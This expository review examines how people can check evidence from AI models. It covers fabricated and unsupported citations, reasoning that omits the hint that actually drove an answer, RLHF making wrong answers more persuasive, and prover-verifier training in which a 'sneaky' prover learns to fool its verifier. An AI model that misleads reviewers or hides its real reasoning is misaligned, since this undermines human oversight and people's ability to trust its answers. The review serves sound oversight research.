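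Some invented references reach print. A paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, which Xu and colleagues could not find. An audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet*, summarized in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023 and one of every 277 from early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) warns that such references then spread into bibliographic databases. A search may therefore return a record of a paper that does not exist.

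Web addresses are easier to check. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links from ten systems and counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search invented 3.0% of its links, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent invented 13.3%. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed. In a separate test, the share of dead links fell below 1% when Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could check their links before answering.

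### Real sources that do not support the claim

A working link is a low bar. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as research agents on questions that required combining several sources. A program checked whether each cited link opened. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the facts. These are the results for six of the models:

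| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For GPT-5.4, at least 46 of every 100 citations led to a page that was on the right topic but did not support the claim (93.7 − 47.7). Someone who glanced at the linked page would probably accept these citations.

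More searching made the problem worse. With a limit of two tool calls, 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims were supported, but with a limit of 150, only 17% were. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many passages.

The percentages depend on strict grading rules. The judge failed any claim it was unsure about, and it treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it. If the citation applied only to the last sentence, the others would fail unfairly. To calibrate the judge, the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

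AI judges can also be too lenient. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a legal citation whose page number the researchers had replaced with a wrong one. The quotation was about analyzing statements in context, but the new page discussed competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, although a simple text search for the quoted words would have exposed the error.

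Many bad citations are partly right, so *Verified Misguidance* (2026) scores them on five levels instead of two. An answer may drop a qualifier from its source, reverse the direction of a finding, or attach a claim to a passage that is barely related to it. For example, an answer may say that a drug helps patients when the trial it cites found that the drug helped patients under 50. A reviewer will find the drug, the trial and the benefit on the cited page, and may not notice that the answer left out the age limit.

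A true claim can also have a citation that doesn't fully support it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) required models to back their clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. Claude Opus 5's quotes fully supported only 37.1% of its claims, but the share of supported claims rose to 85.1% when another AI searched the sections the model had read. In these cases, the reviewer needs a better quote and would be wrong to reject the claim.

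### Sources the model did not use

A model can write an answer first and then cite whichever passage looks close enough, which researchers call post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one citation in seven was post-rationalized on questions based on Wikipedia. They compared an ordinary model with three search agents that developers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The agents did no better, and one was slightly worse. This is unsurprising, because the reward was the same whether or not the citations were post-rationalized.

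Research on the internal workings of one such system suggests the same. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that van Dort and Heuss found that the mechanism that adds a citation can work independently of where the model got the statement.

Models also sometimes base claims on search results that they received but never cited. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, which studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with controlled tests of the companies' models. A reviewer can't check the uncited results, and may wrongly conclude that the claim has no source.

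### Outdated and irrelevant sources

In an August 2026 test, a researcher asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an article on PayPal's own website. The answer was wrong because Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. The article was genuine but old, so it would have seemed to confirm the answer to a reviewer who opened it without checking the date.

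In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) gave Luna and six set-ups of freely downloadable models the same search results about 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. They called a citation unfaithful if the cited page contradicted the answer. When a model relied on search snippets alone, 6.4% of its answers carried an unfaithful citation, compared with 2.3% when it cited a page it had opened. These figures measure a lack of support, not whether the model used the page.

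The comparison doesn't prove that skipping the page caused the errors. The least accurate model, Qwen3-8B, also skipped reading most often, opening no page in 76.0% of its searches. A further experiment, on 50 outdated claims about sports, gives better evidence. Google's Gemma model endorsed 14 of the claims when it had to find the right page among the search results, and none when the researchers put that page in its input.

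A model can answer incorrectly even when it has the right page. Walters and colleagues examined how strongly each layer of a model favored a footballer's old and new clubs after a transfer. When two models failed, some of their later layers favored the new club, but the old one overtook it before the answer. The page had influenced the models' internal predictions without changing their answers.

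Sources can be irrelevant as well as old. *BizSage* (2026) introduces a research agent for business studies and compares it with other agents on literature surveys. About 40% of the real papers cited by one competitor, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields, a problem that a program checking only whether papers exist would miss.

### Where a multi-step agent goes wrong

In a typical research agent, a searcher extracts or summarizes material from web pages, a researcher turns it into notes and an orchestrator writes the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared each component's output with its own input in three open-source systems. Statements counted as errors if the input didn't support them, or if they had lost their citation, had an incomplete citation or relied on uncited material.

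In AI-Q, a system from the chip company Nvidia, the results were:

| Component | Sampled outputs with a mistake | Final-report errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The orchestrator made the fewest mistakes in this table but received most of the blame. One reason is that much of what the other components write never reaches the report. Another is that tracing starts at the final report and stops at the first component found to have made a mistake. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, only the orchestrator is blamed.

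Mistakes seem to be more common when a model combines sources. AI-Q's searcher summaries, which each cover several pages, had mistakes 62.0% of the time, while the snippets it copied from single pages had problems 3.8% of the time. In another system, MS-Agent, summaries of single pages were wrong 0.9% of the time. Model quality also matters. TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model throughout, often attributed made-up statistics to its sources.

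When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator the copied snippets instead of the researcher's notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information had nearly the same effect. The standard errors were three to four points, so chance could account for some of the gain.

### OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is a medical search tool that answers clinical questions with citations. The company claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations from the tool's answers to 150 standard prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the cited papers supported the tool's claims.

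Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined OpenEvidence's advice about medications. They found mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose, according to the UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). When asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarized research that did not apply. These errors are too few to show how often OpenEvidence is wrong, but they show that a tool with genuine references can still give dangerous advice.

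A clinician could catch the dosing error by comparing the doses if the cited paper gave the correct one for the same drug and condition. If the paper reported only that the drug worked, or gave a dose for a different kind of patient, the clinician would need the official label or a pharmacist. A clinician who knew the usual range might notice the error without looking anything up, but others would have no particular reason to check.

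For the miscarriage question, the clinician would have to compare the patients and treatments in the research with the case at hand. Checking the summary against the paper would not be enough, because an accurate summary can still describe the wrong study. The clinician also could not tell from the cited papers whether the tool had left out a more suitable study. Bergsbaken advises clinicians to use such tools alongside other resources.

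### Evidence about the model itself

Some flags describe how the model reached its answer, the most familiar being the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how complete this reasoning is. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. In the other cases, a reviewer would have read an argument for the answer that left out the hint that caused it.

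The problem persists in later models. In the 2026 experiment with a rigged calculator, Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct result without mentioning that the tool had returned a different one. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which suggests that written reasoning may leave out more in the future. These results don't show how often current models' reasoning is unfaithful. The share of hints that a model mentions applies only to tests with hints, and the model may need to write out more of its work on a harder problem.

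Some saliency maps have a related problem. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. A map that reflects what the network learned should change drastically. Maps made by some methods, including guided backpropagation, barely changed and looked much like the output of a program that simply traces edges. Plain gradients passed the test. The maps that failed still looked convincing because people would expect a good explanation to highlight an object's edges.

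Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, applied a similar test to written audits. An AI auditor received 60 passages from AI laws and policies and had to report what each one required. In some conditions, it also received evidence from inside a second model that had processed the passage, such as readable labels for that model's active features. In one condition, Yoo secretly swapped this evidence for evidence from another case.

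The auditor cited the wrong evidence almost as often as the right evidence (9.65 versus 10.13 citations per report). Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5 for correctness and for misuse of evidence. Of the 60 reports with swapped evidence, 39 scored at least 4 on both, so they were largely right about the policy but relied on irrelevant material. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The reports could be correct because the auditor still had the policy passage.

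Even when the internal evidence was the right evidence, reports that relied on it scored 3.25 for tying their claims to the policy, compared with 4.52 for reports based on marked passages and notes about the text. Supplying both kinds raised the usefulness score slightly, from 4.68 to 4.92, but increased misuse in every case. The auditor was a small model with seven billion parameters, and a stronger one might notice the swap. But a reviewer can't tell from the number of citations or the quality of the conclusion whether the evidence belongs to the case.

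### Training on human approval

Companies commonly use people's ratings to train language models to produce answers that people approve of. Suppose the raters have five minutes and approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. The model gets the most approval by answering correctly, but when it can't, it can raise its approval rate above 40% only by making its wrong answers more convincing. Because the training rewards whatever the raters approve, the model can learn to do this without anyone intending it.

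In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to spot a model's mistakes. People had three to ten minutes to judge the model's answers to questions about long stories, or programs it had written to a specification. After the model was trained with RLHF, people accepted its wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on the stories and 18 points more often on the programs, although it had not become better at either task. The model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

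This is especially dangerous for flagged evidence, because training can shape the evidence as well as the answer. In their 2026 experiment, Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect on grade-school math, where training on people's preferences made some wrong answers harder to catch. Rewarding correct answers instead removes the direct incentive to persuade, but the agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested were trained this way and still cited sources they had not used. Developers can also train models specifically against deceptive solutions, but a reviewer usually can't tell how a model was trained, and polished evidence doesn't indicate that the answer is right.

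## Can models be trained to give checkable answers, and what accuracy does it cost?

Training a model on people's approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. Developers can instead train the model to write answers for a separate checker, and train the checker on wrong answers designed to fool it. In the first experiment with this method, on school math problems, the model's solutions stayed easy for people to judge. But its accuracy improved only half as much as when developers rewarded correctness alone.

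*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment run at OpenAI. A large language model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The verifier stands in for a person, who may also have to judge work they couldn't have produced. Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in 2021, according to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which extends them to several provers and verifiers.

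### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two properties. Here π(x) is the prover's solution to problem x, and v is the verifier's decision, which is 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

- Completeness: for every problem x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover π′ of the same kind, if π′(x) is wrong, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

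A useful verifier needs both completeness and soundness, since it can satisfy the first by accepting everything and the second by rejecting everything. Soundness is harder to establish because it covers wrong solutions that nobody has written yet. A verifier may reject every mistake a model makes and still accept a wrong solution designed to fool it. Neural networks can't meet either standard perfectly, so the researchers looked for a prover that is usually correct and a verifier that withstands a limited set of attacks.

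They also proved a theorem about an idealized game in which the verifier commits to a rule and the prover then responds as well as it can. If the prover could write any solution, completeness and soundness would hold exactly when the game is in equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its strategy. This is because a prover looking for wrong solutions would find any that the rule accepts, so a rule that accepts even one can't be the verifier's best. Real language models can't produce every possible solution, and training may never reach the equilibrium, so the theorem is a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee the result.

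### One round of the game

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) used GSM, a collection of grade-school math problems with known answers, plus about 100,000 similar problems generated with ChatGPT. The experiment trained the prover on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half. Both models were from the GPT-4 family, but the prover's initial training had used about 1,000 times as much computation as the verifier's.

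Each round begins by training the verifier on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so that it learns to score the correct ones higher. The prover is then instructed to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earns reward for solutions that convince the verifier, but these must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models. The next verifier therefore learns from examples that include the tricks that fooled the last one.

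For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions. Let c be the verifier's score for one solution minus the average score of its batch. The reward is

- c, if c is above zero and the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky);
- −c, if c is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role;
- −1, if c is zero or below.

In one of OpenAI's example problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplies 3 by 5 to get 15 for Shawna's age, then 15 by 5 to get 75 for her father's. Both multiplications are right, but the first should use 3 instead of 5 as the multiplier. The table shows the rewards for both roles on the same four solutions to this problem, using invented scores.

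| Solution | c | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (45), clearly written | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong (75), subtle flaw | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct (45), confusingly written | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong (36), obvious flaw | −1.2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the confusing correct solution gets a larger penalty than the subtly wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this to prioritize being convincing over being correct. They also tried a reward with the opposite priority, but it worked less well. Under that reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed so much in style that a very small model could tell them apart. A verifier can then get good scores by recognizing the style, without learning to check the mathematics. With the reward in the table, the two kinds of solution became hard to tell apart by style in later rounds.

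### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues assigned solutions to 75 contractors and collected 15,983 judgments. The contractors had no calculator or scratch paper and 45 seconds to decide whether a whole solution was valid. They saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each model. The researchers left out problems on which a model's solutions were all correct or all wrong, and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

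For comparison, the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, often solving the same problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still right. Contractors took longer to judge them and, by OpenAI's count, made nearly twice as many errors as on solutions from before this training. The contractors' accuracy fell most on questions the model could not reliably solve, where a reviewer is needed most.

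After the prover-verifier game, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the untrained starting model's. The helpful prover was much more accurate than the starting model, but less accurate than the prover trained only to be correct.

The evidence about deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report in their summary that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training progressed. This comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors had one minute per solution and saw the early rounds first, over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline, but learning can't, because practice would have made people better. Some separate evidence suggests that the flaws became subtler. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the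 wrong solutions, the average portion became more valid over the rounds, while the worst portion remained clearly flawed. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such solutions to train critic models, which help reviewers find mistakes.

The size of the verifier also matters. Training went similarly with verifiers that used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computation. With a verifier at 1/10,000, training was unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not get harder to fool over successive rounds. A prover can probably predict the mistakes of a model like itself more easily. Poorly chosen training settings might also explain the failures at both extremes. The human evidence on the equal-sized verifier comes from the same flawed pilot.

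Within the range of sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, none of the researchers' three attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier 1/100 the size of the prover. Two of them still succeeded against a verifier 1/1,000 the size of the prover until the fourth round. It is unclear where a person would fall on this scale, because a person's ability to check mathematics has no obvious equivalent in computation.

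### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to give answers that are checkable as well as correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy in OpenAI's experiment at 60% with a prover-verifier game and 80% with training for correctness alone, a tax of 20 percentage points. If the game kept half of the gain from correctness-only training, the starting model must have been about 40% accurate.

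The tax can cancel out the benefit of easier checking. Suppose each model answers 100 questions. The checkable model gets 40 wrong and the other gets 20 wrong. If reviewers miss 15% of the errors in checkable solutions and twice that share in the others, they accept

40 × 0.15 = 6 wrong answers from the checkable model

20 × 0.30 = 6 wrong answers from the other.

The checkable model also gives 20 fewer correct answers. The comparison is rough because the doubling is based on OpenAI's figure for human errors, which counts correct solutions that reviewers rejected as well as wrong ones they accepted. If the checkable model lost 10 points of accuracy, reviewers would accept 4.5 of its wrong answers, and its advantage would be clearer.

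Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which Kirchner and colleagues cite for the idea, proposes measuring such losses by the extra computation needed to make up for them. If a model must always write two solutions and keep the better one to match its competitor, the tax is 100%. Leike argued that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers could easily switch to another company's model.

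Part of the accuracy loss probably arises because a language model works out its answer as it writes, so the same text is both its scratch work and its explanation to the reader. Good scratch work may include false starts, repeated calculations and private shorthand, all of which make an explanation worse. Training the model to write only what a small verifier can check may therefore restrict how it solves the problem. The reward adds to this by penalizing correct solutions that the verifier scores poorly.

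The same model also played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, with different instructions for each. The helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round, possibly because training the sneaky role changed the weights that both roles shared. None of these causes makes a loss of accuracy inevitable, and Kirchner and colleagues say their measurement may overstate the loss. They suggest letting one model find the answer by any means and training another to turn its work into a readable justification.

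### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They train a solver only to get correct answers, then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, the translator is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

Kirchner's definition of completeness requires the prover to answer every problem correctly. Kim and Lee's is closer to what a reviewer needs, because it requires only that the verifier accept the answers that are correct. A model can therefore make mistakes and still be perfectly checkable if the verifier rejects them all.

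They used Llama-2-7B, a small model released in 2023, as the solver and translator, and an even smaller Qwen model as the verifier. On 1,024 test problems the results were:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator lost only one correct answer in 1,024, so it almost eliminated the drop in accuracy. The comparison with the original game is less reliable. Kim and Lee changed several of the game's details and stopped after the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one. They also note that their version gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of that version's accuracy loss.

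The translation is the weak point. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and 99.8% met this standard. But they gave the translator the solver's answer and instructed it to end with that answer, so a high match rate is unsurprising. They also instructed it to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward didn't depend on whether it did.

One example shows that a translation can pass this test and still leave out the reasoning. The problem is to find the total number of books a library lent over two days, if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The trained solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator gives the 42 and the 126 and then writes "Answer: 168", without the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two numbers and writes "Answer: 126". Because the two texts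 contain the same steps, a reader can tell which answer is right only by working out the missing one. That is easy here, but a missing step in a difficult proof could take hours to reconstruct.

When the solver is wrong, the reward scheme can also give a translation that exposes the mistake a lower reward than one that partly conceals it. The translator must still argue for the wrong answer, and its penalty depends on how convincing the verifier finds the translation compared with the batch average. If the translation is more convincing than average, the penalty equals the margin in standard deviations. If it is less convincing, the penalty is 2, which is larger than any such margin in a batch of four.

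If every step is present and correct, a translation is good supporting evidence even if the solver guessed. A developer who wants causal evidence would need a stricter test, such as changing an intermediate number in the solver's work and seeing whether the translation changes too. Kim and Lee did not test either kind of evidence on people. They observed that the translations became shorter and better organized, but the library example became shorter partly because it left out a necessary step.

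### The older dispute about interpretable models

Researchers argued about a similar trade-off before they trained language models to be checkable. An interpretable model is one people can follow from input to output, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) called it a myth that such models must be less accurate than opaque ones. The claim applies especially to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of loan applicants' incomes and debts.

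*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives an example from credit scoring. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac, found that all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data, and that making them more complex did not help. The paper's explanation is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so some are likely to be simple. Hoadley's interpretable models even outperformed the opaque ones, possibly because their problems were easier to find and fix.

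Other comparisons have found that interpretable models are slightly less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but by a limited margin, and a study of public policy problems that found no trade-off. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) introduces a very compact model that performs nearly as well as its strongest competitors. The opaque competitors' leads were small enough to be due to chance. Only the Explainable Boosting Machine had a statistically significant lead, and it is also interpretable but has many more parts. The compact model therefore seems to have lost more accuracy by being small than by being interpretable.

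Interpretable models can also take more work to build. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) points out that Rudin's position allows for this, since finding an accurate interpretable model for a particular problem may take time, effort and expert knowledge. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the simplest models took much longer to train. They call this extra training time an "interpretability tax". They did not compare the models with opaque ones, so their results don't show whether interpretability reduces accuracy.

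The strongest objection is that for some problems, nobody has found a good interpretable model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that there are many such problems, and cites Watson and colleagues' view that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. But patients' results depend on the doctor's final decision as well as the model's accuracy, so a somewhat less accurate model could do more good if doctors catch more of its errors.

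The legibility tax is a different trade-off from the one Rudin discusses, which is about replacing an opaque model with one that people can follow. In OpenAI's experiment, the prover remains opaque, and only the text it writes becomes easier to check. An interpretable model doesn't necessarily give checkable answers either. A lender may understand every rule in a short credit model and still be unable to tell whether an applicant will repay. Evidence that simple models work well on loan data therefore doesn't show that a language model can write checkable solutions without losing accuracy, and a loss of accuracy in school mathematics is not evidence against Rudin's argument.

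### Beyond school mathematics

Researchers have tested parts of this approach on other tasks, but not the full game with human reviewers.

| Work | Tasks | Trained with known answers? | Who checked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | School mathematics | Yes | Small models and contractors |
| Kim and Lee | School mathematics | Yes | A small model |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 tasks, including logic and algorithm puzzles | Yes | GPT-4o mini |
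| Roytburg and colleagues | Competition mathematics, graduate science, law-school logic | No new training | Small models |
| *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* | Graduate science | No new training | Claude Haiku 4.5 |

The best evidence that training models to give checkable answers need not reduce accuracy outside mathematics comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They removed the answer from a model's written reasoning and asked a second model to work it out from what remained, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if the second model reached the same answer both times. Training a small model only for correctness made its reasoning sufficient less often on 17 of the 40 tasks. On a task that involved transforming a grid of numbers, for example, the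 reasoning often shrank to a vague plan even as the answers improved.

Yu and colleagues then added the sufficiency score to the reward for a correct answer. The reasoning became easier to use, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the correctness reward alone. For eight tasks where the reasoning had been especially poor, they first gave the model examples of clear reasoning from a stronger model. With enough examples, final accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. Clarity and accuracy both improved, but the examples also showed how to approach the tasks.

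Their score is easier to satisfy than completeness and soundness together, because reasoning that points clearly to a wrong answer gets full marks and no sneaky prover searches for arguments that would fool the checker. The result shows that a model can learn to write out more of its steps without losing accuracy, but not that a reviewer would reject its wrong answers more often.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested 12 models that developers had not trained for checkability. The researchers gave smaller models the opening portions of these models' reasoning and measured how often this led them to the correct answer. The more accurate models tended to produce less helpful reasoning (a rank correlation of −0.39, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed). The correlation was almost as strong (−0.37) after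 the researchers accounted for the length of the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked eleventh for helpfulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first for helpfulness and was among the four most accurate, which suggests that accurate models don't have to be hard to follow.

The subject also affected whether helpful reasoning was easier to check. In mathematics, small models were better at spotting wrong solutions when the reasoning came from a model that ranked high for helpfulness. In graduate science, this relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length. They think the small models lacked the scientific knowledge to judge the claims. A reader can redo a calculation using only what is on the page, but may need outside evidence to check a statement about a chemical reaction.

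*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested more recent models on 198 graduate science questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for a deliberately wrong answer, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer 6.1% of the time. The rate rose to 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defense. These low rates are encouraging, but they cover only two strategies, and neither model had been trained against the other. A prover trained to exploit Haiku's weaknesses might succeed more often. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a similar exchange between models that weren't trained for it, and warns that the method has no formal guarantee of completeness or soundness.

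All three training methods in the table need known answers, because the reward depends on whether each answer is right. School mathematics has large collections of solved problems, and a program can grade the puzzles. Machine-checked proofs are reliable when people can state the whole problem formally, which they can't do for most leases and diagnoses. To train a model on leases, a company would need thousands of questions that lawyers had already answered. If a lawyer had missed the schedule at the back of a lease and recorded "six months" as correct, training would reward the model for arguing convincingly for the wrong notice period.

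Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers will also write checkable solutions to other problems, but they did not test this. They point out that some correct answers are hard to justify in words. People can recognize a friend's face, but would struggle to write an explanation that a stranger could check.

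## What can be flagged when people cannot follow the inference?

If the property manager overlooked the schedule at the back of the lease, a model can point to it and she can read it herself. If she has read it and believes it applies only to the landlord, pointing to it again won't help. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, call the first case an attention difference, because the AI detected something the expert missed. In a comprehension difference, both have seen the same data but interpret it differently. For example, a hiring manager may treat a gap in a candidate's employment as a bad sign, while an AI calculates that such gaps are unrelated to later performance.

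Highlighting evidence can be enough when people have only overlooked it, but when they cannot follow the inference, they need another way to check it, such as a proof, an experiment or a record of how similar predictions turned out.

### When experts accept advice

Li and colleagues worked out mathematically when an expert should give up her own answer. Their model can be pictured as a doctor and an AI reading a scan with two regions. An abnormality in one region always means disease, and one in the other means nothing. The doctor and the AI may each overlook an abnormality, but neither sees one that isn't there. Each must also judge which region matters, and may get it wrong.

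Suppose the doctor sees no disease, the AI recommends a diagnosis of disease, and she can see its reasons. If the AI found an abnormality in the region she considers important, she should change her mind, no matter how skilled she is. If it found nothing there and relies on the other region, she should change her mind only if her judgment about which region matters is unreliable enough compared with the AI's.

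In the simplest version, abnormalities are equally common in both regions and nobody overlooks one. Let p be the chance that the doctor picks the right region and q the chance that the AI does. When they pick different regions, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)].

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, this is about 31%, so she should keep her diagnosis. It reaches 50% only when q equals p. A highlight on the other region doesn't affect the calculation, because she has already seen what is there.

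Li and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that radiologists rely on AI more for lung cancer than for breast imaging. The main difficulty in lung cancer is spotting the nodule, whereas in breast imaging it is interpreting an abnormality that everyone can see. The finding fits the theory, but the two tasks may differ in other ways.

An AI that hides its reasons can be more persuasive than one that shows them. Suppose the doctor would put the chance of disease at 90% if she knew she had overlooked something, and at 40% if she knew the AI had only interpreted the same findings differently. If she can't tell which happened and thinks there is a 30% chance of an oversight, her estimate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%, and she accepts the advice. But hiding the reasons can never improve a doctor's accuracy if she only wants to be right. Li and colleagues find that hiding them can help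 when experts reject good advice to protect their reputations, because following the AI looks less like an admission of poor judgment when its reasons are hidden.

Their analysis also gives a reason to show evidence when the doctor and the AI agree. Both may conclude that there is no disease, even though the AI detected and dismissed an abnormality in the region the doctor considers decisive. If she sees the abnormality flagged, she may correct an error they would otherwise have shared.

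These results assume that the expert weighs probabilities perfectly and that the AI never marks things that aren't there. The main conclusions still hold if there are occasional false marks. But the conclusions reverse if false marks are the main problem and oversights never happen, and hiding the reasons then makes the AI less persuasive.

### A pattern in knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that are the same for any two equivalent knots. Some invariants are geometric and others algebraic, and connections between the two kinds are hard to find. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected that a knot's geometry was related to its signature, an algebraic invariant whose value is a whole number.

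They trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of the knots in a test set, compared with a baseline of 25%, which was good evidence that some relationship existed. Gradients, the basis of many heat maps, then showed that three measurements influenced the prediction most. A second network given only these three did equally well.

Two of the measurements are the parts of a complex number μ, and the third is a length λ. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

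slope = Re(λ / μ),

where Re means the real part. A simple linear model based on the slope alone also predicted the signature with 78% accuracy. At that point they no longer needed the network, because a short formula captured everything it had extracted from the geometry.

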